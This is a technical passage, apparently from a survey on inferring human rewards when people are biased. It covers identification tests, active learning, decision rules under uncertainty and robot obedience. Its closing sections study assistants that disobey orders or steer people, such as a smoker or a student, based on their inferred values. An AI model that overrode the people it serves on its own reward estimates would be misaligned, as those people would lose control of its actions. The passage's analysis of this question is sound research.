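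A high-noise model in the library limits the damage to reward inference. Under this model, the posterior on the reward stays close to the prior. As the model gains weight, the observer's overall posterior therefore moves away from a wrong answer and back towards the prior, without identifying the true reward.

The warning can also fail to appear. In the film example, an entry that chooses at random predicts films on 50 per cent of evenings. Its divergence is 0.0823, almost four times that of the film-lover model, so after 1,000 evenings the odds against it are typically more than 10²⁶ to 1. A predictive check shows that both of the other models are badly wrong, but the random entry gains no weight because they still predict better than it does. If they had predicted films on 10 and 90 per cent of evenings, the random entry would have gained almost all the weight.

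It can also come too late. In the procrastination example described earlier, the observer who didn't allow for discounting attributed the delay to noise only when the person did the work on the last day. Even then, in Steinhardt and Evans's version, the estimate of how much the person cares only returns to about where it started. An assistant that acted before the last day might already have cancelled the task.

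### People who are still learning

Most planners in a library turn a reward into a fixed policy. But people often don't know at first what they will enjoy, so their behaviour changes as they find out. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that earlier work on modelling suboptimal people assumes a fixed policy. Their example is a film recommender whose user is still discovering which genres they like. The diners in Evans and colleagues' model can learn whether a shop is open, but they already know how much they like its food.

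Suppose a viewer would enjoy thrillers more than comedies by 1, with β = 1, but at first expects the opposite. They choose a thriller 27 per cent of the time for the first 50 films, then realise their mistake and choose thrillers 73 per cent of the time. An observer's library has two fixed policies, one for each preference. After 50 films, the observer's odds are typically about ten billion to one that the viewer prefers comedies. After 100 films the odds are even, and after 150 they are about ten billion to one that the viewer prefers thrillers, even though the viewer's tastes never changed.

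Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can learn from seeing a person's choices but not how much the person enjoyed them. They consider two assumptions about how people learn.

The weaker assumption is that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then identify good actions by recommending whatever the person did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person loses at most f(T) in total over T choices, an observer who follows this rule loses at most 1 + f(T).

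But the observer can't recover the rest of the reward. The proof uses a person who picks the same option every time. They might value only that option, or they might value all the options equally. They lose nothing in either case, so both rewards are consistent with no-regret learning, and the observer can't tell which is correct, however long they watch. The observer therefore can't learn the person's second choice, which they would need if the first were unavailable.

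Under the stronger assumption, the person makes Boltzmann choices according to their current estimate of each option's reward, and these estimates approach the true rewards. The observer can then use the share p(a) of all past choices that went to each option:

R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average of log p over all options) + constant

This approach treats the whole record as if it came from one fixed Boltzmann policy. It works because the early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record. For the viewer who was wrong about thrillers, the inferred advantage of thrillers over comedies is typically 0 after 100 films, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000. The true advantage is 1.

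Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper bound on this method's error. If the total error in the person's own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than that, so its average error goes to zero. The bound is looser if the person rarely chooses some options, since the observer has little evidence about them. A similar result holds for decisions with several states, where the observer learns action values in the states that the person visits often.

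This guarantee concerns the reward itself, whereas stacking is judged only by its predictions. The guarantee depends on knowing β and on the person eventually learning what they like. But a myopic person may never try the champagne, and someone with confirmation bias can get stuck on an inferior option. An observer who assumed these people had finished learning would infer that they prefer what they settled for.

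The paper contains no experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann choice doesn't capture the limits on human reasoning, and they leave learners with such limits to future work. A library could include learning models alongside its fixed planners, but each would need assumptions about how quickly the person learns and what they believed at the start. A viewer who moves from comedies to thrillers may have discovered a taste they already had or acquired a new one, and a learning model with a fixed reward can represent only the discovery.

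## Evidence that can separate reward from bias

When two explanations predict the same behaviour, the observer needs evidence from cases where their predictions differ. The observer can get this evidence by changing the person's situation, controlling the results of their choices, setting tasks whose reward it already knows, or asking questions. Each approach requires a further assumption, some of which are normative.

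### Changing one feature of a choice

The table gives one choice for each pair of models in the five-member library described earlier. It assumes that people value money in proportion to the amount, that the noisy person discounts only slightly, and that the short-sighted person ignores anything more than two steps ahead.

| Possible models | What the observer offers | How the behaviour differs |
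|---|---|---|
| noisy or short-sighted | 1 now, or 5 later, first two steps away and then six | only the short-sighted person stops waiting at six steps |
| noisy or naive hyperbolic | $100, or $110 a day later, starting today and then in 30 days | only the discounter usually takes the $100 today but the $110 next month |
| noisy or mistaken | a walk to a closed shop, before and after a clear notice | only the mistaken person's behaviour changes |
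| noisy or risk-averse | a guaranteed 4, or a coin toss for 0 or 10 | the noisy person usually tosses the coin |
| short-sighted or naive hyperbolic | 1 now, or an ever larger prize six steps away | only the discounter eventually waits |
| short-sighted or mistaken | a distant reward, after proof that it exists | only the mistaken person starts to pursue it |
| short-sighted or risk-averse | 1 now, or a guaranteed 5 in six steps | only the risk-averse person waits |
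| naive hyperbolic or mistaken | a route past the doughnut shop, after news of what is open | the discounter still gives in |
| naive hyperbolic or risk-averse | a guaranteed 4, or a coin toss for 0 or 10, paid immediately | only the risk-averse person takes the 4 |
| mistaken or risk-averse | a bet on a traffic jam, then a bet against one | the mistaken person overvalues one bet, the risk-averse person neither |

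These tests fail if the change also affects the reward. For example, someone with a bill due today may have a good reason to take $100 now.

Economists' exclusion restrictions, described earlier, state this requirement explicitly. In the film example, noisy neighbours lower only the expected value of tomorrow after an early night, by 1. If the share of early nights falls from 69 to 48 per cent, the log-odds fall by 0.9, so with β = 1,

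γ = (fall in log-odds) / (fall in tomorrow's value) = 0.9 / 1 = 0.9

An exclusion restriction can also be wrong. Abbring and Daljord show that it limits which choices are possible. If the log-odds had fallen by 1.5, γ would have to be 1.5, which the model doesn't allow. In that case, the noise may be spoiling tonight as well.

For a present-biased person, the same calculation gives only the product bδ if the change affects only the next period. Abbring and colleagues show that, when only one later period remains, more restrictions of this kind can't separate b from δ. The observer also needs a change to the reward two periods ahead. If nothing the person does in between affects that reward, its weight today is bδ², and dividing the response to this change by the response to a change one period ahead gives δ.

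Another option is to restrict the form of the reward. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) uses assumptions from economic theory about the shape of the payoff function to identify the discount factor. One such assumption might be that each extra hour of sleep is worth less than the one before.

### Forcing an option to fail

Under Biechy and colleagues' passive theorem, an observer cannot tell a biased listener from an unbiased one with different tastes. They also have a theorem about intervention, which applies to confirmation bias. In their model, a person with this bias notices every success, but is less likely to notice a failure the more they expected the option to succeed.

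A person's belief about an option is a Beta(A, B) distribution, which is roughly what someone would believe after A successes and B failures. Its average is A/(A + B). The probability that a biased person notices a failure is at most C × (1 − average)^p, where p is above 1 and a smaller C means a stronger bias. The test works as follows:

1. The observer picks an option that the person believes is good.
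2. It makes the person choose this option m times in a row, and makes it fail every time.
3. It then lets the person choose freely, and classifies them as biased if they pick the same option again.

An unbiased person counts m failures and expects the option to succeed at a rate of A/(A + B + m). A strongly biased person has probably counted them all as successes, and expects a rate of (A + m)/(A + B + m). With A = 5 and B = 1, both start out expecting a rate of 83 per cent. After 16 forced failures, the unbiased person expects 23 per cent and the biased person expects 95 per cent, so the unbiased person will probably leave and the biased person will stay.

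To choose m, the observer first sets the largest error rate it will accept, δ. Chance can affect the result, because the person chooses by random draws from their beliefs. The proof limits each of five possible problems to a probability of δ/6:

- the biased person notices a failure
- the unbiased person's draw for the tested option is still high
- the draw for a rival option is unusually low, so the unbiased person stays
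- the biased person's draw for the tested option is low
- the draw for a rival option is unusually high, so the biased person leaves

A longer block makes the second and fourth problems less likely, so the required length is the smallest m that brings the probability of each down to δ/6. Biechy and colleagues give a formula for this length. The guarantee also requires the person to start out confident enough that they are unlikely ever to notice a failure. If they start out less confident than that, no block length satisfies the theorem.

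In one simulation with δ = 0.1, the formula required 260 failures, but about 16 were enough to classify 95 per cent of users correctly. In a free-choice version, the option fails only when users pick it. This version took 27 rounds, but unbiased users had 9.6 failures on average instead of 16.1, because they soon stopped picking the option. With a much weaker bias, the free-choice version didn't reach 95 per cent accuracy within 600 rounds, while the forced version needed about 24.

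The test can't detect a fixed distortion that hides successes but never turns a failure into a success. Suppose a listener enjoys 60 per cent of the songs of one type but notices only half of these successes. They behave exactly like an unbiased listener who enjoys 30 per cent. Both notice every forced failure, so the test leaves the odds between them unchanged. Forced successes could separate them, because the biased listener would miss some, but the paper analyses only forced failures. If a fixed bias sometimes turns failures into successes, forced failures do separate the biased listener from the unbiased one, though the theorem doesn't specify how many are needed.

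The simulated users all followed the model, but a real person might stay with the option out of habit, or because it has a long record of success. An unbiased person who has seen 50 successes and 10 failures would still expect a success rate of 66 per cent after 16 more failures. The observer therefore has to know how confident the person was at the start, and why.

Biechy and colleagues also gave the records to Qwen3-4B, a small language model. With choices alone, it did no better than guessing. When the record included forced failures, its yes-or-no answers were right up to 68 per cent of the time. Its confidence scores were more useful, ranking a biased user above an unbiased one up to 92 per cent of the time.

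### Fitting the bias where the reward is known

An observer can first watch the person do tasks whose reward it knows, as Shah and colleagues did when they trained a planner. It can then use its posterior over the person's bias as the prior over that bias when inferring an unknown reward.

Suppose an observer favours "values smoking" over "values health but is short-sighted" by 9 to 1. The observer gives the smoker five tasks with money, in which short-sighted people take the tempting option 80 per cent of the time and other people 20 per cent. The smoker takes it four times. That result is 64 times as probable if the smoker is short-sighted as if they are not, so the probability that they value health rises from 0.10 to 0.88.

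That calculation assumes that anyone who is short-sighted about money is also short-sighted about smoking. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that the two are unrelated, the probability rises only to 0.49. The person also has to want what the task offers, because someone who finds the game boring may choose quickly and look short-sighted.

### Asking before temptation arrives

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studies how to learn what someone wants when temptation affects their choices. The thesis uses an economic model by Gul and Pesendorfer in which a person first picks a menu, such as a restaurant, and later picks an item from it. Each item has a commitment utility c, its value without temptation, and a temptation utility t. At the table, the person picks the item with the highest c + t. Beforehand, they value a menu at

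U(menu) = highest (c + t) on the menu − highest t on the menu

Suppose Dana has c = 5 and t = 0 for salad, and c = 2 and t = 4 for cake. Eli has c = 2 and t = 3 for salad, and c = 5 and t = 1 for cake. For both of them, c + t is 5 for salad and 6 for cake, so they both eat cake whenever they can.

| Person | Value of salad only | Value of cake only | Value of a menu with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 2 | 2 |
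| Eli | 2 | 5 | 3 |

We can't tell Dana from Eli by their meals alone, but we can by their choice of restaurant. Dana prefers a restaurant without cake, while Eli prefers one without salad. Milli proves that for any record of what a person consumes, another person could have the same record and exactly the opposite commitment preferences.

Menu comparisons remove the ambiguity. Asking someone to compare {x} with {x, y}, and {y} with {x, y}, reveals which item they would choose and which tempts them more. The observer can use these answers to sort the items by choice and by temptation. A menu's value depends only on its most tempting item and the item the person would choose, so every menu is equivalent to one containing just those items. Ten items form 1,023 menus with at most 55 different values. With n items, the observer can learn the full ranking of menus with a number of questions proportional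 to n² log n, or an approximate ranking with a number proportional to n log n.

Restricting one's own options in this way is a commitment device. Milli cites studies in which such devices helped people save more, eat more healthily and smoke less. But the method relies on the person foreseeing the temptation. A naive version of Dana would expect to order the salad at either restaurant and so would see no reason to avoid the one that serves cake.

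### Statements and corrections

The observer could also ask the smoker whether they regret smoking, but it needs a model of how people answer such questions to interpret the reply. Suppose smokers who value health say they regret smoking 80 per cent of the time, and those who value smoking say the same 20 per cent of the time, to avoid disapproval. If the smoker says they regret it, the probability that they value health rises from 0.10 to 0.31. If those who value smoking instead claim regret 60 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 0.13. Asking repeatedly adds little if the person gives the same polite answer each time.

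Milli similarly treats corrections as approximately rational choices among options that may be implicit. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so they probably expected its next action to be worse than no action. The type of feedback is also informative, because a person who switches the robot off instead of nudging it probably expects serious harm.

It is harder to model every action on a social network as a rational choice. For Twitter, Milli built a model that used one strong signal, such as a request not to see a post, to learn how to interpret likes, clicks and replies. Such a model can infer that someone who keeps clicking on provocative posts doesn't value them, because it assumes that the request reflects the person's values more reliably than the clicks do.

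### Making the normative assumption explicit

Seeing how a person reaches a decision might help an observer separate explanations that fit the person's behaviour equally well. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand that only one possible hand could beat, but Bob is playing as if he holds that hand. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two possible rewards are exact opposites in this hand.

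If Alice were a computer program, the observer could read the code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The observer could then tell the two explanations apart, provided the variable called "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone studying a brain would first have to work out what its signals represent.

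Inspecting the smoker this way might reveal one process that seeks nicotine and another that seeks health, but the observer would still have to decide which to count as the reward.

The same decision arises with menus. A complete set of comparisons can show both what Dana prefers in advance and what tempts them, but calling c the reward assumes that Dana's judgement before dinner should overrule their judgement at the table. A designer can state this assumption and build it into the joint posterior by defining R as c and treating t as part of the planner. Another designer could define R as c + t and conclude from the same answers that Dana should have the cake. The two disagree about what should count as Dana's reward, so asking more questions about Dana's choices could not show that either is wrong.

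### Choosing the next observation

When several tests are possible, the observer can compare how much it expects to learn from each. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, distinguish the quantities a learner wants to know from nuisance parameters, which also affect the data. Here, the reward is the target and the bias is the nuisance. Let I(X; Y) be the mutual information between X and Y, the expected reduction in uncertainty about X from seeing Y. For a possible observation Y,

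information about the reward = I(R; Y)

information about the bias = I(R and bias; Y) − I(R; Y)

Suppose a film is worth 0 or 1 and γ is 0.4 or 0.9, with all four combinations equally likely. The observer can either watch the person for another quiet evening or ask them a question about money. A patient person (γ = 0.9) gives the patient answer 90 per cent of the time, and an impatient person (γ = 0.4) gives it 10 per cent of the time.

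| First observation | Bits about the film's value | Bits about the discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| one quiet evening | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| one question about money | 0 | 0.53 |

An observer that chooses evidence only for what it reveals about the reward will start by watching quiet evenings, because at first the answer to the money question gives no information about the film's value. A film worth 0 with γ = 0.4 and a film worth 1 with γ = 0.9 both lead to early nights 69 per cent of the time. Quiet evenings alone can therefore provide, on average, at most half of the one bit the observer needs about the film's value.

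If the rate over many evenings is about 69 per cent, only those two explanations remain, and learning γ would also reveal the film's value. Observing another evening then provides almost no information, while a question about money provides about 0.53 bits about the film's value. With enough of these questions, the observer can learn the full bit.

Ignoring the bias can even move the observer away from the truth, which Sloman and colleagues call negative interference. Suppose the film is really worth 0 and γ is 0.4, but the observer starts 90 per cent sure that γ is 0.9. After many quiet evenings, the probability it gives the true film value falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If two impatient answers about money first made it 90 per cent sure that γ is 0.4, the same evenings would raise that probability to 0.9.

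Sloman and colleagues prove that this effect can be so strong that no fixed amount of data is guaranteed to overcome it, and that a better estimate of the nuisance parameters reduces the threat. The observer therefore has to divide a limited number of observations between learning about the reward and learning about the bias. It could alternate between the two or maximise the total information about both, but maximising the total may use questions on details of the bias that don't affect the inferred reward.

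The best type of evidence can also change as the observer learns. In an experiment on choosing between demonstrations and comparisons, Milli found that demonstrations were best early on, when the observer knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better for refining the estimate later. All these calculations assume that the library contains the person's real bias. If it doesn't, the test calculated to be most informative may only help the observer choose between wrong explanations.

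### Cost and consent

The most informative test may be unpleasant for the person taking it. Biechy and colleagues assign a penalty to each forced failure, and consider even 16 in a row far too disruptive for ordinary use because people would become frustrated or leave. They recommend stopping as soon as the expected information no longer justifies the burden on the person.

If one user in ten is biased and the test is right 95 per cent of the time for both groups, about a third of the users it labels as biased are not. A system that tried to correct those users' supposed bias would be working against beliefs they had formed sensibly.

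Biechy and colleagues also call for a strict ban on fabricating outcomes, for low-stakes tests with people's consent, and for counter-evidence that people can check. Consent can make the original test less useful, since an unbiased person who knows that the failures are staged has no reason to abandon the option. Showing someone a product's real failure record avoids this problem, but the observer can't choose how strong that evidence is.

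Interventions can also create the behaviour that the observer takes as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They say a machine overrides a person's reward when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret under that reward. This definition has no neutral starting point, so it also counts a failure to make someone perfectly rational as overriding their reward. They acknowledge that the definition doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

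## Choosing actions under the joint posterior

An assistant that has watched the student or the film-watcher will eventually have to act, for example by suggesting a route or planning an evening. At that point, its posterior may still include rewards with different best actions.

### Planning for the mean reward

One answer is to average the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and plan as if the average were the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that no other policy has a higher expected return. The return of a policy π is a weighted sum of rewards:

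V(π, R) = Σ w(s, a) × R(s, a)

Here w(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. These weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so

expected V(π, R) = Σ w(s, a) × (posterior mean of R(s, a))

The right-hand side is the policy's return under the mean reward, so the best policy for the mean reward is also the best on average.

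Suppose a film is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 2.6 with probability 0.4, and the person is rested today. Choosing early nights forever is worth 20 in either case. Choosing films forever is worth 12 in the first case and 28 in the second, which averages 18.4, so the assistant should choose early nights. Planning with the mean value of a film, 1.64, also gives 18.4 and therefore the same choice.

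The same argument applies to a library of bias models. The assistant computes the mean reward under each bias model and averages these means, weighting each by its model's weight. If the assistant will carry out the plan itself, it then plans for this average reward without any bias. If the person will carry out the plan, their bias affects what they do, so w depends on the bias model.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that Choi and Kim found the best policy for the mean reward can be inconsistent with the expert's behaviour, so they use the single most probable reward instead. But the assistant is supposed to depart from a biased person's behaviour, and a compromise can be sensible. Suppose the student is equally likely to prefer the library or the bar, the preferred place is worth 1 and the other 0, and a café where they can read over a beer is worth 0.6 either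 way. The café has the highest mean reward, since the library and the bar each average 0.5. It is the best choice under neither reward, but it avoids the risk of choosing the place worth 0.

### Putting rewards on one scale

Averaging rewards from different bias models requires a common scale, which observed behaviour doesn't determine. Suppose the posterior puts probability 0.8 on a reward that gives an action +1, and probability 0.2 on another bias model's reward, which gives it −1. Doing nothing is worth 0 under both. The action's mean value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the assistant should take it. Multiplying the second reward by 5 and dividing that model's β by 5 leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, but the action's mean value becomes 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the assistant should do nothing.

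The designer therefore has to choose a scale, and each choice makes an assumption about the person.

| How the designer sets the scale | What this assumes |
|---|---|
| the same β in every bias model | people with different biases choose equally carefully |
| best outcome worth 1, worst outcome worth 0 | the same amount is at stake whichever reward is true |
| rewards that add up to 1 over all states and actions | someone who likes many things likes each of them less |
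| one dollar worth 1 | money matters equally under every reward |

The second method also depends on which outcomes the designer includes. Suppose the library is worth 2 and the bar 0 under one reward, which has probability 0.6, while the library is worth 0 and the bar 1 under the other, which has probability 0.4. After rescaling, the library is better by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Now add an outcome the assistant would never choose, missing the last bus home, worth −8 under the first reward and 0 under the second. The first reward's range grows from 2 to 10, so the library's rescaled advantage under that reward shrinks from 1 to 0.2, and the bar becomes better by 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28.

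Fixing the value of money seems easier to defend, because the designer can at least ask what the person would pay for an evening in the library. With any method, the designer can also report how much the scale would have to change to reverse the decision. In the first example, the second reward would have to be more than four times as large.

### A reward and its negative

If a reward and its negative have equal probability and the same scale, their mean is zero. Every policy then has the same expected return under the mean reward, so the assistant can't use it to choose between them. This happens if the library gives equal weight to a model of a person who plans well and to Armstrong and Mindermann's negated version of that model.

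A third reward with a small probability can then determine which action the assistant chooses. If a reward and its negative each have a probability of 0.495, they cancel out, and the assistant will maximize whatever reward has the remaining 0.01.

The cancellation matters less when the two probabilities differ. At odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the original reward, the mean is that reward multiplied by 9/11, which has the same best policy. The best policy is also the same at 1,000 to 1, so two designers whose odds against a perverse planner differ by a factor of 100 can still agree on what to do.

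### Which priors change the decision

One way to measure the prior's influence is to find which priors would change the assistant's action. Suppose that, compared with leaving the student alone, steering them to the library is worth +1 if they prefer studying and −2 if they prefer the bar. If p is the probability that they prefer studying, steering has an expected value of p − 2(1 − p), so the assistant should steer when p is above 2/3.

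With the likelihoods from the student's evenings, this gives a threshold for the prior on the naive hyperbolic model:

| Evenings that ended in the bar | Lowest prior at which steering is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.00006 |

After one or two evenings, designers with priors between 0.01 and 0.5 will disagree about what to do, but after three they will all steer.

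The threshold also depends on the stakes. If steering a student who prefers the bar lowers reward by 4 instead of 2, steering requires p above 0.8, which after one evening requires a prior above 0.47 on the hyperbolic model. If it lowers reward by 8 or more, no prior on that model can justify steering after one evening, because even if the student is known to be a hyperbolic discounter, the probability that they prefer studying is only 0.89. Setting the stakes means comparing one possible reward with another, so it also requires a common scale.

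With the same stakes, the assistant should intervene only if the prior probability that the smoker values health rather than smoking is above 2/3, however long it watches. Designers whose priors range from 0.01 to 0.5 will therefore all leave the smoker alone, even though they disagree about the smoker's values. If helping a smoker who values health had a value of 2 and interfering with one who doesn't had a value of −1, the threshold would be 1/3. Designers with priors above 1/3 would then intervene and the others would not, and more data would never resolve their disagreement.

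### Cautious rules

Planning for the mean treats a certain reward of 0 the same as an even chance of +100 or −100. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to be more careful than this. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and forgets that there might be lava. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer intended. Because the training area had no lava, the written reward gives no evidence about how the designer would value it, and the posterior includes rewards that penalise lava heavily.

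The robot draws a set of rewards from the posterior and chooses the path with the best worst-case return across them. In simulated grids, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it over the whole path, probably because no single sampled reward then had to capture the dangers of every terrain.

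A worst-case rule needs a reference point, since adding a constant to one reward can change which reward is worst. For the student, the library is worth 1 under one reward and −2 under the other, and the bar is worth 0 under both. The worst case is −2 for the library and 0 for the bar, so the rule picks the bar. Adding 5 to every value in the second reward changes no preference, but the worst cases become 1 for the library and 0 for the bar, so the rule picks the library. Planning for the mean reward doesn't have this problem, because the constant raises both options equally.

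Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first gave the robot's starting state the same value under every reward, which encourages the robot to stay put when unsure. The second used the average behaviour in training, and the third used the range of available paths. The training average worked best in their tests, but they expect the best choice to depend on the situation. They also note that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would stay away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

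Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two approaches. Their method chooses the policy that maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return over the worst few per cent of rewards)

At λ = 1 the method plans for the mean reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst rewards. In one test, it was used to decide when a factory should replace ageing parts, without knowing how much damage old parts would cause. It never replaced them at λ = 1, because the average damage was low, but at λ = 0 it always replaced the oldest parts and sometimes replaced newer ones. Intermediate values greatly reduced the worst losses while lowering the average return only slightly.

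Another option is to minimise the largest possible regret. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) studies this rule for treatments that might help or harm and finds that the rule randomises when the data leave both possibilities open. For the student, steering with probability 1/3 limits the expected regret to 2/3 under either reward.

The table applies these rules to the student, with a prior of 0.01 on the hyperbolic model. The probability that the student prefers studying is 0.32 after one evening, 0.84 after three and 0.997 after five.

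| Rule | After 1 evening | After 3 evenings | After 5 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean reward | leave alone | steer | steer |
| λ = 0.5, worst 5 per cent | leave alone | leave alone | steer |
| worst case, compared with leaving alone | leave alone | leave alone | leave alone |
| smallest worst regret | steer 1 time in 3 | steer 1 time in 3 | steer 1 time in 3 |

The last two rules ignore the probabilities, so the assistant can't use what it learns until it rules out one of the rewards completely. Under Brown and colleagues' rule, the assistant can use weaker evidence than that, but it still needs more than it would under the mean.

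Caution can also preserve a demonstrator's bias. In a second version of their method, Brown and colleagues measure each policy against the demonstrator's return. The follow-up paper *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that this encourages the assistant to imitate the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and to improve on them where it is clearer. This is reasonable if the demonstrator is competent, but the smoker's reward stays uncertain, so the assistant would keep supplying cigarettes.

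### Acting from a set of feasible rewards

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, start from the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with a person's behaviour. They want to generalise that behaviour to a new environment where these rewards recommend different policies. They point out that the feasible set is unbounded, so the worst-case regret is infinite unless the designer restricts the set. They prefer to average over the set, but show that the usual flat prior over a cube of rewards favours some policies over others.

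The film example has a similar problem. If the film's value is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 3, early nights are best whenever it is below 1.8, which has a probability of 0.8. A prior that is neutral about the film therefore strongly favours one policy. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose a set of rewards in which every policy is equally likely to be the best one. They derive a formula for the average of the rewards in that set that fit the behaviour, and plan with that average. However, their prior depends on the environment, so one that is neutral between films and early nights on quiet evenings generally won't be neutral when the neighbours are noisy. The method also assumes that the observer knows how the person's rewards lead to behaviour, so it doesn't average over a library of bias models.

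*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no planner. For each of several people who share a reward, the designer states the most that their behaviour can fall short of optimal. The observer then keeps only the rewards that satisfy all these limits. Suppose one person always watches films and another always goes to bed early, and each loses at most 0.5 per evening. If being rested is worth 2 and γ is 0.9, a film must be worth between 1.3 and 2.3.

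This allows for any kind of bias, but the limit of 0.5 is an assumption about how badly people choose. If it is too low, the observer may exclude the true reward. The limit also has no meaning without a scale for the reward, so the method makes the rewards add up to 1. Even then, a reward that is the same everywhere satisfies every limit, so the assistant needs a further rule to choose among the rewards that remain.

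### Asking, or leaving the choice to the person

An assistant can also ask before acting. After one evening, with a prior of 0.1 on the hyperbolic model, the student prefers studying with probability 0.54. Steering without asking has an expected value of about −0.4, so the assistant should leave the student alone. A completely reliable answer would let it steer only the students who prefer studying, for an average gain of 0.54. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the interruption itself lowers the expected value by less than 0.54.

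An unreliable answer, like the smoker's polite regret, may be worth nothing. Suppose students who prefer studying say so 80 per cent of the time, and students who prefer the bar also say they prefer studying 20 per cent of the time. Asking is then worth about 0.24. If the 20 per cent rises to 60, the probability that a student prefers studying is below 2/3 even when the student claims to, so the assistant would leave the student alone whatever they said.

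Another way to involve the person is to offer a short menu of plans. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) studies how to choose a few policies so that, for each candidate problem, at least one has low regret. It proves that this is equivalent to dividing the problems into groups and finding the policy with the lowest worst-case regret for each group. In the earlier example, the assistant had to plan ten evenings for someone who liked either only early nights or only films. A single plan could lose 5, but if the assistant offers one plan of early nights and one of films, the person can choose the right one and lose nothing.

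How much steering helps depends on how the person chooses. A Boltzmann-rational student who prefers studying will usually pick the library without help, so steering them gains little. A naive discounter standing outside the bar will pick the bar from any menu that includes it, but might have chosen the library if the assistant had asked that morning. When the person makes the final choice, the assistant needs the joint posterior over reward and bias, because the mean reward doesn't predict what the person will choose.

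### Obedience when the model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what the person wants from the orders and acts on that estimate. If the robot's model is right and each decision is independent of the next, acting on the posterior mean never does worse on average than obeying. It does better if the person sometimes gives a poor order.

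These results can fail if the model is wrong. A wrong β doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses the single reward that best fits the orders, because the error only rescales that reward. But it can change the actions of a robot that plans for the posterior mean, because β determines how much the evidence counts against the prior. Suppose the observer of seven films and three early nights started with odds of 10 to 1 that a film was worth 1 rather than 2.6. The posterior mean value of a film is then 2.1 at β = 1, which makes a film the better choice, but only 1.2 at β = 0.1, which makes an early night better.

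Leaving out a feature the person cares about can do more damage. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they should have been, but still did better than robots that simply followed orders. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a model with too many features.

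They also propose that the robot obey the first ten orders and test whether the reward that best fits each order on its own would have led to the same action. If the robot's model has the right features, the actions should nearly always match, so if they often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check helped when features were missing and reduced performance only slightly when none were.

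The simulated people were all Boltzmann-rational, so the study doesn't test systematic bias. A smoker who keeps ordering cigarettes would pass the check, because a reward for smoking explains every order. An assistant that obeys protects the smoker from its own mistakes about what the smoker wants, but not from the smoker's lapses.
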